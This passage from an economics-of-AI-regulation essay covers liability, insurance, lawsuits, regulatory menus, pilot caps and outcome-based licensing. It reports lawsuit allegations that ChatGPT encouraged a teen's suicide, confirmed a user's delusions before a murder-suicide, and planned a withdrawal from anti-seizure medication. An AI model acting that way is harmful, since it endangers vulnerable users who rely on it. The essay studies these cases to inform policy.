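The argument about evidence is a good one, and Ramakrishnan accepts the problem behind it. He doubts that victims will easily find expert witnesses, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access. He proposes a narrower remedy. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. This would spare many victims the hardest part of their case,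 and a developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

Victims would still have to prove causation under either remedy. Under the bill, families poisoned by a terrorist would not need to show that a developer was careless, but they would need to show that its model had helped the terrorist. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm for five years, which makes publication less attractive than in Ramakrishnan's example. But the best evidence that a harm was foreseeable may be the developer's own research, so the bill would give some developers another reason not to do that research.

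The 12-month rule has a similar drawback. It could in principle cover 100 separate deaths that no one has connected, which is sensible because deaths matter as much when they are spread out as when they happen at once. But someone has to count them, and often only the developer could start. The developer has a reason not to, because the hundredth death would make it strictly liable for all of them.

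The bill is also limited to the harms that developers are least able to pay for. The Institute describes failures on a scale "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and a developer may not be able to absorb them either. The key provisions it lists include neither minimum assets nor compulsory insurance. The bill would keep negligence claims alongside strict liability, but this does not restore the advantage that Ramakrishnan sees in negligence, because a developer that will lose everything under strict liability gains nothing by avoiding negligence.

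Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalize developers for remaining ignorant of harm. A developer that lost a suit would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that outsiders need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

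### Whether insurers could do the watching

An insurer could supply the money that a developer lacks. Suppose the developer with $1 billion must insure the other $4 billion of a possible $5 billion loss. If the insurer can see whether the developer has bought the monitoring, it can cut the premium by $20 million, because monitoring reduces its expected losses by 0.5% of $4 billion. The developer saves another $5 million on the part it bears itself, so it buys the monitoring. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium is the same either way, and the developer doesn't buy the monitoring because it would save only $5 million. Insurance would then compensate victims without reducing the expected number of them.

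An insurer, like a regulator, therefore cannot fully observe what a firm does. Its advantage is that it can refuse to cover a firm that won't let it look. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers use that power well enough to reduce harm overall, even though insurance gives firms less reason to be careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks but says it did not fund the research.

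Trout's answer depends first on how badly firms behave without insurance. If customers already punish a firm for faulty products, insurers have little to add. Insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because markets give firms little reason to prevent them and managers tend to be overconfident about rare events. Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI, including a race for market share and too little spending on safety research that would also benefit rivals.

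Insurers may then reduce the harm, but their record is mixed. They have sometimes audited firms, paid for safety research, set safety codes and lobbied for stricter laws. At other times they have sold cover too cheaply to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Competition can make this worse, since a developer that dislikes one insurer's inspections can switch to another.

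Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would cover a few large developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He expects no such insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own outright.

Members of a mutual have good reason to inspect one another if one developer's carelessness could cost the others billions, and they understand the technology. But they would also be rivals, who might be reluctant to open their records to one another, and they would share an interest in keeping bad news from regulators. A mutual also does not make a very large loss any smaller, and a catastrophe that ruined all its members would still leave the victims unpaid.

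### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also reveal what a regulator cannot see. In American civil cases, a process called discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A court can order a developer to hand over records that no reporting law covers, such as internal warnings before a launch or the number of conversations its safety systems flagged. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that lawyers investigating car accidents have helped bring about recalls.

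Negligence suits reveal more about a company's conduct than strict-liability suits, because the plaintiff has to find out what the company did. A strict-liability suit could end in full compensation without anyone asking who approved the release. Ramakrishnan thinks the loss of information would be limited, since plaintiffs who hope for punitive damages still have reason to look for wrongdoing. The Raine family, for instance, alleges in its complaint that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. The family made this allegation at the start of the suit, and OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough.

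The number of cases has grown since the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that their son had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. It gave the court fuller chat logs under seal. There are decent reasons to keep a dead boy's conversations private, but the public cannot check either side's account of them.

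One pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt his estate's suit against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit could run alongside one in state court over the mother's death, not whether OpenAI was at fault. The state case has since joined a dozen others in a combined proceeding.

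On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate suits against OpenAI using the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also counted five private suits. On 16 October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI did nothing although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule their daughter followed to come off her anti-seizure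 medicine.

If the Habib case reaches discovery, the parents' lawyers could ask whether OpenAI's systems flagged their son's conversation, what the company does with such flags and how many it receives. But these suits come from families who had reason to suspect a chatbot, so even full disclosure would reveal little about harms that nobody has connected to a model.

As of late October 2026, none of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached trial, and many may settle first. The first major chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, when a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury will weigh the evidence. The states' suits could end the same way, since many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August 2026.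 How much the public learns about how OpenAI handled users in crisis may then depend on whether the states insist that any settlement require publication.

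## Can rules be designed so that developers reveal the risks they know of?

A lawsuit reveals what a developer knew, but only after someone has been harmed. Economists have looked for ways to reveal it sooner. In one, the regulator offers a firm several sets of rules and lets it choose. If safe and risky firms would choose differently, the regulator can tell from the choice which kind of firm it is dealing with.

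### Regulation by menu

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to regulate a firm that knows its own costs when the regulator doesn't. If the regulator sets a price to cover whatever cost the firm reports, the firm will exaggerate. The regulator does better to publish a menu that assigns a price and subsidy to each reported cost, set so that the firm earns most by reporting its true cost.

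Suppose a regulator wants a job done that costs an efficient firm $6 million and an inefficient one $10 million, and half the job costs each firm half as much. Either firm would accept $10 million for the whole job, but the efficient one would make a $4 million profit. The regulator could instead offer $8 million for the whole job or $5 million for half of it. The inefficient firm would lose $2 million on the whole job and break even on half, so it would choose half. The efficient firm would make $2 million either way, so an extra dollar for the whole job would be enough to make it choose that option.

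The regulator now knows which type of firm it is dealing with, and it has cut the efficient firm's gain from $4 million to $2 million. It can't cut the gain to zero, because the efficient firm could pass itself off as inefficient and make $2 million by doing half the job. Economists call this gain an information rent. To get the truth, the regulator also gives up half the job when the firm is inefficient.

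Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden action in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the regulator sees the firm's final cost but cannot tell whether a high cost reflects difficult work or a lack of effort. The regulator offers a menu of contracts, ranging from a fixed price, under which the firm keeps every dollar it saves, to reimbursement of much of the cost. An efficient firm takes the fixed price and works hard, while an inefficient firm takes reimbursement and has less reason to economise. The regulator accepts this because a contract that reimbursed the inefficient firm less would be more tempting to the efficient one, which would then need a larger rent to keep it from posing as inefficient.

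### A two-track menu for AI developers

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this reasoning to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article. He complains that lawmakers write rules for firms whose costs, motives and daily conduct they cannot see. He says he works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms that judged merit better than people did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. He presumably knows these cases well, but the companies are also his clients or partners, and their experience with hiring tools may not apply to frontier models.

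*WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary, describes the article's remedy as a choice between two tracks. On Track A, a developer gives a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules. On Track B, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable, with penalties set to match the harm to society.

An invented example shows how the tracks could separate safe developers from risky ones. On Track A, a developer pays $5 million for an audit, and a risky developer also pays a $100 million fine if the auditor catches it, which happens 60% of the time. On Track B, a developer pays $10 million for a bond (money set aside against claims) and pays for all the harm its model does, which is $2 million for a safe developer and $40 million for a risky one.

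| | Track A | Track B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $5 million | $10 million + $2 million = $12 million | A |
| Risky developer | $5 million + 60% of $100 million = $65 million | $10 million + $40 million = $50 million | B |

Without the bond, Track B would cost the safe developer only $2 million, so both developers would choose it and the regulator would learn nothing from their choices.

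The menu depends even more on what an audit can detect. The risky developer prefers Track A if its chance of being caught is below 45%, because at 45% the expected cost of Track A, $5 million plus 45% of the $100 million fine, equals the $50 million it would pay on Track B. Doubling the fine would lower the threshold to 22.5%, provided the developer could pay it. Safe developers would switch to Track B if auditors wrongly fined them more than 7% of the time.

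When the menu works, auditors on Track A meet only safe developers and never have anyone to fine. A government might conclude that the audits were a waste of money and cut them. Risky developers would then start to move to Track A.

Weak audits also bring back the information rent, which goes to the risky developer. If auditors catch only 30% of risky developers, Track A costs such a developer $35 million. To draw it back to Track B, the regulator could charge it for only 60% of the harm it causes. Track B would then cost the risky developer $34 million and the safe one $11.2 million, so the two would again choose different tracks. But the regulator would have to forgive $16 million of harm to get the risky developer to identify itself, which would weaken that developer's incentive to take care.

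*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes a menu, in which developers can choose whether to seek certification from private bodies that government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of their models. That protection is worth most to the developers whose customers do the most damage. If such suits would cost a safe developer $2 million and a risky one $40 million, and certification costs $5 million, only the risky one has a financial reason to apply. Just as life insurance attracts people who know they are ill, the scheme attracts the wrong applicants unless the certifiers are good at turning them away.

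In an auction, a firm acts on private knowledge by deciding how much to spend. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that firms submit models to a regulator, which rejects any that miss a minimum standard. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the better one in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. In the paper's experiments, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. However, the main analysis assumes that the developer and the regulator test on data drawn from the same source, so it doesn't account for a mix of uses that the regulator can't observe. A firm's bid would show how much it wanted to sell its model, but not where the model fails.

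These schemes all work only if the developer knows something worth revealing. *WSJ Opinion* notes that some companies do not know their own type, such as start-ups still learning about their systems. The same could easily be true of the largest frontier developers.

### When the developer doesn't know either

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, considers a developer that can offer its model in two periods, a short run and a long run. Each user gains from the model, but its use harms other people, for example through fraud, and the total harm rises in proportion to the number of users. The paper assumes that nobody knows how large the harm per user is, and that the developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator. Neither changes its mind on learning that the other disagrees, and the regulator cannot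 observe how optimistic the developer is.

In a hypothetical example, the model has a million potential users and is worth $10 to each of them in each period. The harm to others is either $5 or $25 per user. The regulator thinks the two amounts are equally likely, so it expects $15. The developer thinks the lower amount is 90% likely, so it expects $7. The two periods count equally.

A tax on realised harm, which works like strict liability, makes the developer pay $5 or $25 per user once the harm is known. The developer can charge each user the full $10 and expects to pay $7 in tax, so it releases the model to everyone at once. The regulator expects this release to produce a net loss of $5 per user. Liability fails here because the developer doesn't expect a large bill, even though it could pay one and victims can trace every dollar of harm.

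A tax on expected harm, based on the regulator's own estimate, charges $15 per user in the first period and an amount based on the updated evidence in the second. The developer loses $5 on every early user, so releasing the model to everyone immediately is no longer profitable. It will still accept some early losses to learn whether the model is safe enough to sell widely. But because it is 90% sure it will learn that it is, it overvalues that knowledge and runs too large a pilot. The regulator could correct this with a further tax that depended on the developer's optimism, but if the regulator asked about its beliefs, the developer would understate its optimism to lower the tax.

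How much a pilot teaches depends on its size. Guerreiro and colleagues write μ₁ for the number of users in the first period and κ for the number that makes learning certain. The chance of learning is then

π(μ₁) = (μ₁/κ)^α if μ₁ is below κ, and 1 otherwise

where α lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra user adds less than the one before. With κ at 500,000 and α at 0.5, a pilot of 5,000 people has a 10% chance of settling the question, one of 125,000 has a 50% chance, and one of 405,000 has a 90% chance.

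The best pilot balances that chance against the harm done along the way. Let N be the number of potential users, and let Λ be the expected later gain per potential user from a successful pilot, divided by the expected loss per pilot user. (If the periods counted unequally, Λ would also include their relative weight.) The best size is

μ₁ = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

In the example, a successful pilot brings good news half the time, and wide release is then worth $5 per person. The expected gain is therefore $2.50, the expected loss per pilot user is $5, and Λ is 0.5. The best pilot has 125,000 users. The optimistic developer, facing the tax on expected harm, would expect a gain of $4.50 and choose a pilot with 405,000 users.

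| Rule | Users in the first period | Expected net benefit, on the regulator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the developer bears no harm | 1,000,000 | −$10 million |
| Tax on realised harm | 1,000,000 | −$2.5 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 405,000 | $225,000 |
| Cap on the pilot, then approval or withdrawal | 125,000 | $625,000 |

The last row is the rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. In the first stage, the regulator lets a model go straight to the public if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and otherwise caps the number of users at the best pilot size. In the second stage, the regulator uses the pilot's results to decide whether to approve wide release or order the developer to withdraw the model. If the pilot showed nothing, the regulator still expects $15 of harm for $10 of benefit, so it orders the withdrawal.

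The regulator can apply this rule without knowing how optimistic the developer is. Every developer in the model wants at least as many early users as the regulator does, so each one admits as many as the cap allows. The rule also works when a developer can't pay for large harms, since it doesn't rely on payment.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the cap has an advantage only over taxes at a constant rate per user. In an appendix, they show that a tax does just as well if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that sells the wrong number of licences, though such a tax is effectively a cap.

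A larger weakness is that they measure every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer in the example was right about the odds, immediate release would bring an expected $7.5 million over the two periods and the capped pilot only about $2.6 million, so the tax on realised harm would have been the better rule. The case for the cap therefore depends on developers being too optimistic, which is plausible for companies racing each other to market but is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

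The model also answers a different question from Fryer's. Guerreiro and colleagues say their pilot produces information that neither developers nor regulators had before, rather than sorting developers into types. They think taxes on realised harm work well where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risks. In their view, the American reliance on liability rests on the presumption that these conditions hold, while European sandboxes and bans are closer to their own rule.

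Their pilot results become public immediately. In practice, the developer would usually run the pilot, keep the logs and stand to profit from a good result. So the regulator would have to ask the developer for the facts the pilot was supposed to supply.

### How the conclusion changed after 2023

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the first version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found that regulatory approval was not enough and that full liability achieved the best outcome on its own. If developers could not pay for all the harm, combining liability with compulsory testing came close to that outcome. The January 2024 revision kept this conclusion, but by March 2025 Guerreiro and colleagues had replaced it with the two-stage rule.

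Liability no longer has the same role in the later versions because they allow developers and regulators to disagree. The 2023 version assumed that everyone held the same beliefs, so a developer that had to pay for the harm it caused would correctly estimate how much it would owe.

Approval gained its place for a less reassuring reason, which is that the developer in the 2026 paper already has its model. The developer in the 2023 paper also chose how novel its model would be, and more novel models carried more uncertain harms. A regulator that controlled only testing and release could keep a dangerous model from the public, but the developer still had reason to build models that were too risky. If what developers choose to build matters as much as when they release it, the sensible policy is probably to keep liability alongside approval, because even an optimistic developer would then have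 some reason to build something safer.

### Release limits that change over time

Setting a single cap and then making a single decision is a crude way to regulate the release of a technology that keeps changing. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that advances in irreversible steps, through larger training runs or wider roll-out, and learns privately about the dangers as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so it wants the rule with the best worst-case result.

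Under that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more for each further step, and must stop at a hard limit. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain from going up to the limit if it learned nothing on the way.

Because there is no further charge, the developer still responds to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would also want it to stop. The hard limit is for cases where the developer may feel confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would not. Under a steady tax on each step, the regulator's possible loss has no upper bound. The worst case is a long period in which nothing goes wrong and the developer stays just confident enough to carry on. This is a realistic worry for harms that arrive all at once, such as an engineered pandemic, because every quiet month before then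 looks like evidence of safety.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no scheme of charges can improve the worst case by separating developers with strong confidence in their model's safety from those with weak confidence. Letting the developer choose among schemes doesn't help either. The regulator should therefore raise or lower the limit only in response to what it learns itself, even if a developer sincerely claims to have learned that its model is very safe. In a later version, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) add that a moving limit of this kind is the only such worst-case rule that works without the regulator binding itself in advance.

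Planning for the worst case is a severe standard, and a regulator with a reasonable idea of how developers learn might do better with Fryer's tracks. A regulator that follows Koh and Sanguanmoo needs to employ people who can judge a model's safety for themselves, because it cannot adjust the limit based on the developer's confidence.

### Sandboxes in practice

Regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, put ideas similar to both theories into practice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, including 31 national schemes focused on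 AI.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these sandboxes typically offer firms limited waivers from the rules or protection against enforcement. In the theoretical version, Guerreiro and colleagues would instead impose a pilot on a developer that wanted to sell to everyone. A firm that can already release its model freely has little reason to apply for a sandbox, especially if it has risks to hide.

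In theory, regulators learn from sandboxes. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that national authorities in the EU must report each year to the AI Office, the EU's central AI body, on results, incidents and lessons learned, partly to inform later changes to the rules.

There is little evidence that this works. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviewed a decade of the financial schemes and found that the available studies show benefits for participating firms. The studies don't show whether the schemes improved regulation or whether anyone else gained from the innovations. Most of these schemes also relax rules for volunteers, so they provide little evidence of how well a compulsory cap would work.

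### Project Glasswing and the limits of a pilot

Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, many people doubted that a company would hold back a model to learn about its risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos meant to produce information about risks before wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues see it as exactly the kind of pilot their theory predicts.

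Anthropic's restricted release supports only part of the theory. The theory predicts that an unregulated developer will run a pilot only if it expects the harm it would suffer to outweigh its revenue. Anthropic may have expected such harm, perhaps to its reputation, or it may have had reasons that the theory leaves out. For example, the developer of an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software may want to give it first to the people who maintain that software. A voluntary pilot also does not test the second stage of the rule, in which a regulator decides whether release goes ahead. Nor does it show that the company chose the right size of pilot, since the theory predicts that unregulated developers will choose pilots that are too large.

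The theory also does not account for who the pilot users are. In the earlier example of a model that fails 5% of people in crisis, the overall failure rate was 0.59% when those people accounted for 10% of use. In a pilot among selected organisations, where perhaps one conversation in a thousand involves someone in crisis, the same model would fail about 0.105% of the time. A bigger pilot among the same organisations would measure that lower rate more precisely, but it would still not show the failure rate in wider use.

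A regulator could ask for a separate failure rate in each setting and require enough users from the riskiest settings. Bornstein and colleagues point out that American guidelines for drug trials already call for evidence on safety in different groups of patients. But no ethics board would approve a trial that recruited suicidal people to see whether a chatbot made them worse.

Attackers are even harder to learn about from a pilot, because a developer that vets its pilot users is trying to keep them out. A pilot without attacks may show only that the vetting worked. Even without vetting, if one user in 100,000 would attempt something terrible, a pilot of 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 90% chance of including none of them. An attacker who did get in would have good reason to behave until the model was widely available and fewer people were watching. Red-teaming, in which hired experts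 try to make a model do harm, can show what an attack might achieve but not how many people will try one. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their analysis for simplicity.

The second stage of the rule is also useless if withdrawal comes too late. A developer can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or undo what pilot users have already done. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that when release is irreversible, the regulator should allow a model only if its expected benefit already exceeds its expected harm. In the numerical example, where the benefit is $10 and the harm is $15, the regulator would have to refuse release altogether.

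A small pilot can also carry a large risk. In the theory, harm is proportional to the number of users, which is reasonable for fraud or misinformation but fits biological weapons poorly. If one of the 100 users in a pilot made a pathogen with the model's help, the damage could be as great as from a public release.

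## Can an outcome standard be enforced when the mix of uses is hidden?

A regulator can enforce a limit on how often a model may fail without seeing inside the model, by sending it requests and counting the failures. But the failure rate in a sample can differ from the model's true rate, so a developer whose model fails too often may apply for approval anyway and hope for a lucky sample.

### Keeping weak models away

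Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) illustrate the problem with the example of a drug regulator in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. A company pays for a trial, and the results determine how widely it may sell the drug. The company may know whether the drug works, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator therefore sets the rewards so that a company with a useless drug cannot expect to profit from a trial.

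Suppose a drug trial costs $15 million and approval is worth $250 million. If useless drugs pass 10% of the time, the maker of one expects to earn $25 million on average, more than the trial costs, and will apply. If they pass 6% of the time, it expects to earn $15 million, which only covers the trial. The standard for approval therefore affects which companies apply as well as which drugs pass.

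A strict test can also keep good products out. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose whether to apply and how large a trial to run. Companies with weak products run the smallest trial allowed, if they apply at all. If the test is too strict, companies with effective drugs for small markets don't apply because they can't expect to recover their costs. Hossain and colleagues found that the customary 5% threshold fits median revenues in three categories of drugs, but this is a check on the model's arithmetic and provides little evidence about AI.

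Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the same approach to AI. They ask when a regulator that sees only outcomes can keep every non-compliant developer out of the market and every compliant one in. In their scheme, a developer pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence is a formula, fixed in advance, that sets how much the developer may earn, up to a cap R, based on the outcomes the regulator observes.

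Let P be the developer's outcome distribution, meaning how likely each possible outcome is when someone uses its model. The menu must meet two conditions:

- **Obedience.** If P breaks the rule, no licence on the menu has an expected value above C, so the developer cannot expect a profit.
- **Feasibility.** If P meets the rule, at least one licence has an expected value above C, so the developer has a reason to enter.

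Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions exactly when the set of failing distributions is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a developer exactly on the limit fails. In a convex set, any blend of two failing distributions also fails.

Convexity is necessary because a menu that deters two models also deters any blend of them. If a developer uses one model for half its requests and another for the rest, the expected value of any licence is halfway between its values for the two models. Conversely, if the failing set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any distribution outside it. The regulator can then write a licence worth more than C on the passing side of that boundary and no more than C on the failing side.

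### How two failing models can pass

Suppose a rule requires a failure rate below 5% on medical questions and below 5% on legal questions. A developer has two models that each break the rule, and it tosses a coin for every request to decide which model answers.

| | Medical failures | Legal failures | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 7% | No |
| Model B | 7% | 1% | No |
| Coin toss between them | 4% | 4% | Yes |

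In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) point out that companies can silently route requests to cheaper models, and that customers struggle to tell whether a bad answer is due to chance or a worse model. On a benchmark they used, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. A company paid per success would have good reason to use the cheaper model for customers who leave as soon as their task succeeds.

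Singh and colleagues treat the coin toss as a way round the rule because neither model has improved, but this is debatable. Users of the blend face a 4% failure rate in both settings, and an outcome standard is supposed to ignore how a developer gets there. The regulator cannot offer a licence attractive enough for the blend without also attracting a developer offering A or B alone. If it makes the licence less generous, it also shuts out a developer whose single model fails 4% of the time in each setting, because that model produces the same outcomes as the blend.

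Checklists often create this problem. A developer that fails any item fails the whole list, so the failing set combines the failing sets for every item, and a blend of failing models can usually fall outside it. A limit on a single average avoids this, since two models with overall failure rates above 5% cannot average less than 5%. A limit on the overall failure rate is therefore the easiest rule to enforce, but a developer can meet it despite a high failure rate among people in crisis. A separate limit for each setting would protect them better, but it violates the condition.

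A long record of outcomes makes the problem less severe in practice than the theorem suggests. A regulator could test 5,000 requests in each setting and grant the licence only to a developer that passes both tests. With a fee of $15 million and a cap of $250 million, it would design each test so that a model at the 5% limit passes 6% of the time. Models A and B would almost never get a licence, while the blend would pass both tests about 94% of the time. However, the tests would deter compliant developers whose models are near the limits. A model that fails 4.9% of the time in each setting would pass both tests only about 1% of the time, so its developer would not apply. Larger samples would narrow the range of compliant failure rates at which developers are deterred, but would not eliminate it.

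To fix this, Singh and colleagues propose treating every blend of failing models as failing. In the example, this would require the medical and legal failure rates to add up to less than 5%. A developer whose model fails 3% of the time in each setting would have to stay out, even though the model is well inside both limits. Alternatively, the regulator could set a single limit on a weighted average of the two rates. It would then have to choose the weights, and the obvious choice is each setting's share of actual use, which the regulator does not know.

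### Tests of the licence scheme

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. The first had three possible outcomes and three banned distributions: 35%, 35% and 30%; 35%, 30% and 35%; and 30%, 35% and 35%. A developer drew on all three equally, making each outcome equally likely. One regulator compared the evidence with each banned distribution separately and granted a licence because it matched none of them. A second regulator also banned blends of the distributions, and the developer stayed out. The result confirms the mathematics, but someone who thinks a blend is acceptable if its outcomes are could side with the first regulator.

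The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by relying on the background instead of the bird. Singh and colleagues trained one model normally and another with a method that focuses on the groups where the model does worst. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 samples were used to set up the test, the normally trained model's licence never recovered the fee, while the other model's licence rose to the cap. However, the regulator had defined failure as any blend of a normally trained model with random guessing, so it knew almost exactly what a failing model looked like before the test.

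In the third experiment, the rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between the rates at which two groups received a favourable prediction. A developer could bet on its own model's fairness and choose how much to stake. The developer's licence grew when an outcome was better than the rule required and shrank when it was worse. The bet used a rough measure that overstated the gap, so some developers with a gap of 0.5 might stay out even though they complied. Developers began to enter when their gap was about 0.45.

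A developer that bets over time may also want to stop when its results look good, and Chugg and colleagues show how to allow this safely. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1 and on average does not rise for a failing developer. The chance that a failing developer ever reaches a score of 10 is at most one in ten, however long it waits. A promise to pay $150 million at that score is therefore worth at most $15 million to a failing developer, which is no more than the fee.

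Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on developers responding rationally to what they expect to gain. An overconfident developer may pay the fee because it wrongly believes its model complies. They also warn that the cost of entry could favour large companies.

### Whose use does the regulator sample?

The Waterbirds result depended on which pictures the regulator used. In the test images, half the birds appeared on the "wrong" background, compared with 5% in the training images. The two models earned nearly the same on the easy pictures and differed on the hard ones. If the regulator had sampled pictures in the training set's proportions, it would have needed far more of them to tell the models apart.

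A frontier model has no natural test set of this kind. The right sample depends on the mix of uses q, and the company that knows most about q also benefits from an easy test. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) suggests that a deployer declare its mix of uses before an audit and pay a fine afterwards if its actual traffic differs. A developer could do the same for its own app.

Under his scheme, a deployer files a claim about a fixed version of its system, including the model, its instructions and its tools. It might claim that the system fails less than 5% of the time under the declared mix of uses, with a stated confidence level and expiry date. An auditor then tests the system on requests drawn from that mix.

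The model in the earlier example fails people in crisis more often than others. If people in crisis account for 10% of use but the deployer declares only 1%, the audit would show an expected failure rate of 0.149% instead of 0.59%.

To discourage this, deVadoss uses a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading forecasts that gives honest forecasters the best expected grade. Let d be the declared mix, so that d_j is the declared share of setting j. When a request arrives in setting c, the deployer's score is

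S = Σ_j (d_j − 1[j = c])²

where 1[j = c] equals 1 for the setting in which the request arrived and 0 for all the others. The fine is the average score multiplied by a weight λ. A high score is bad, and the expected score works out as

Σ_j (d_j − q_j)² + 1 − Σ_j q_j²

Only the first sum depends on what the deployer declares, and it is zero when the declaration is true. In the example, an honest deployer has an expected score of 0.18, and one that declares that people in crisis account for 1% of use has an expected score of 0.1962.

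An honest deployer therefore still pays $18 million on average if λ is $100 million, while the dishonest one pays $19.62 million. Honest deployers also pay more if their uses are varied. A deployer whose use is spread evenly over eight settings would have a score of 0.875, compared with zero for one with a single use. A regulator could fix this by refunding the part of the fine that depends only on actual traffic. The deployer would then pay only for the difference between its declared and actual mix, and its incentives would stay the same.

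### How much a false declaration can hide

The amount of failure that a false declaration hides is the difference between the failure rates under the actual mix and the declared one:

F(q) − F(d) = Σ_c (q_c − d_c) × p_c

Let t be the share of use that the deployer has moved, on paper, from some settings to others. Moving use from the worst setting to the best one lowers the apparent failure rate the most, so

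F(q) − F(d) ≤ t × (p_max − p_min)

where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest failure rates in any setting. If failure rates range from 1% to 12% and the deployer misdeclares a fifth of its use, it can hide at most 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 percentage points. A system that appears to fail 4.5% of the time could really fail up to 6.7% of the time.

The bound's accuracy depends on how well the regulator knows the worst setting. If the model fails half the time in an untested setting, the same misdeclaration could hide 9.8 points.

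The fine limits how far a deployer will go. Let V be the value of passing the audit. No deployer will pay more than V in extra fines to improve its chance of passing, so λ × Σ_j (d_j − q_j)² can be at most V. With K settings, this means that t is at most ½√(KV/λ), and

hidden failure ≤ ½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(KV/λ)

The regulator has to quadruple the fine to halve this limit. With eight settings, failure rates from 1% to 12%, and a weight of ten times V, the formula guarantees only that the deployer hides no more than 4.9 points. Lowering that guarantee to 1 point would require a weight of about 242 times V, and the charge on honest deployers could then be ruinous without a refund.

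The results in deVadoss's simulation were much better than this guarantee. He generated 500 imaginary deployments with eight settings each, failure rates between 1% and 12%, and a limit of 5%. The deployers could exaggerate the share of use in settings that met the limit. Each audit took 400 samples, and the deployer passed with 11 or fewer failures. V was 1.

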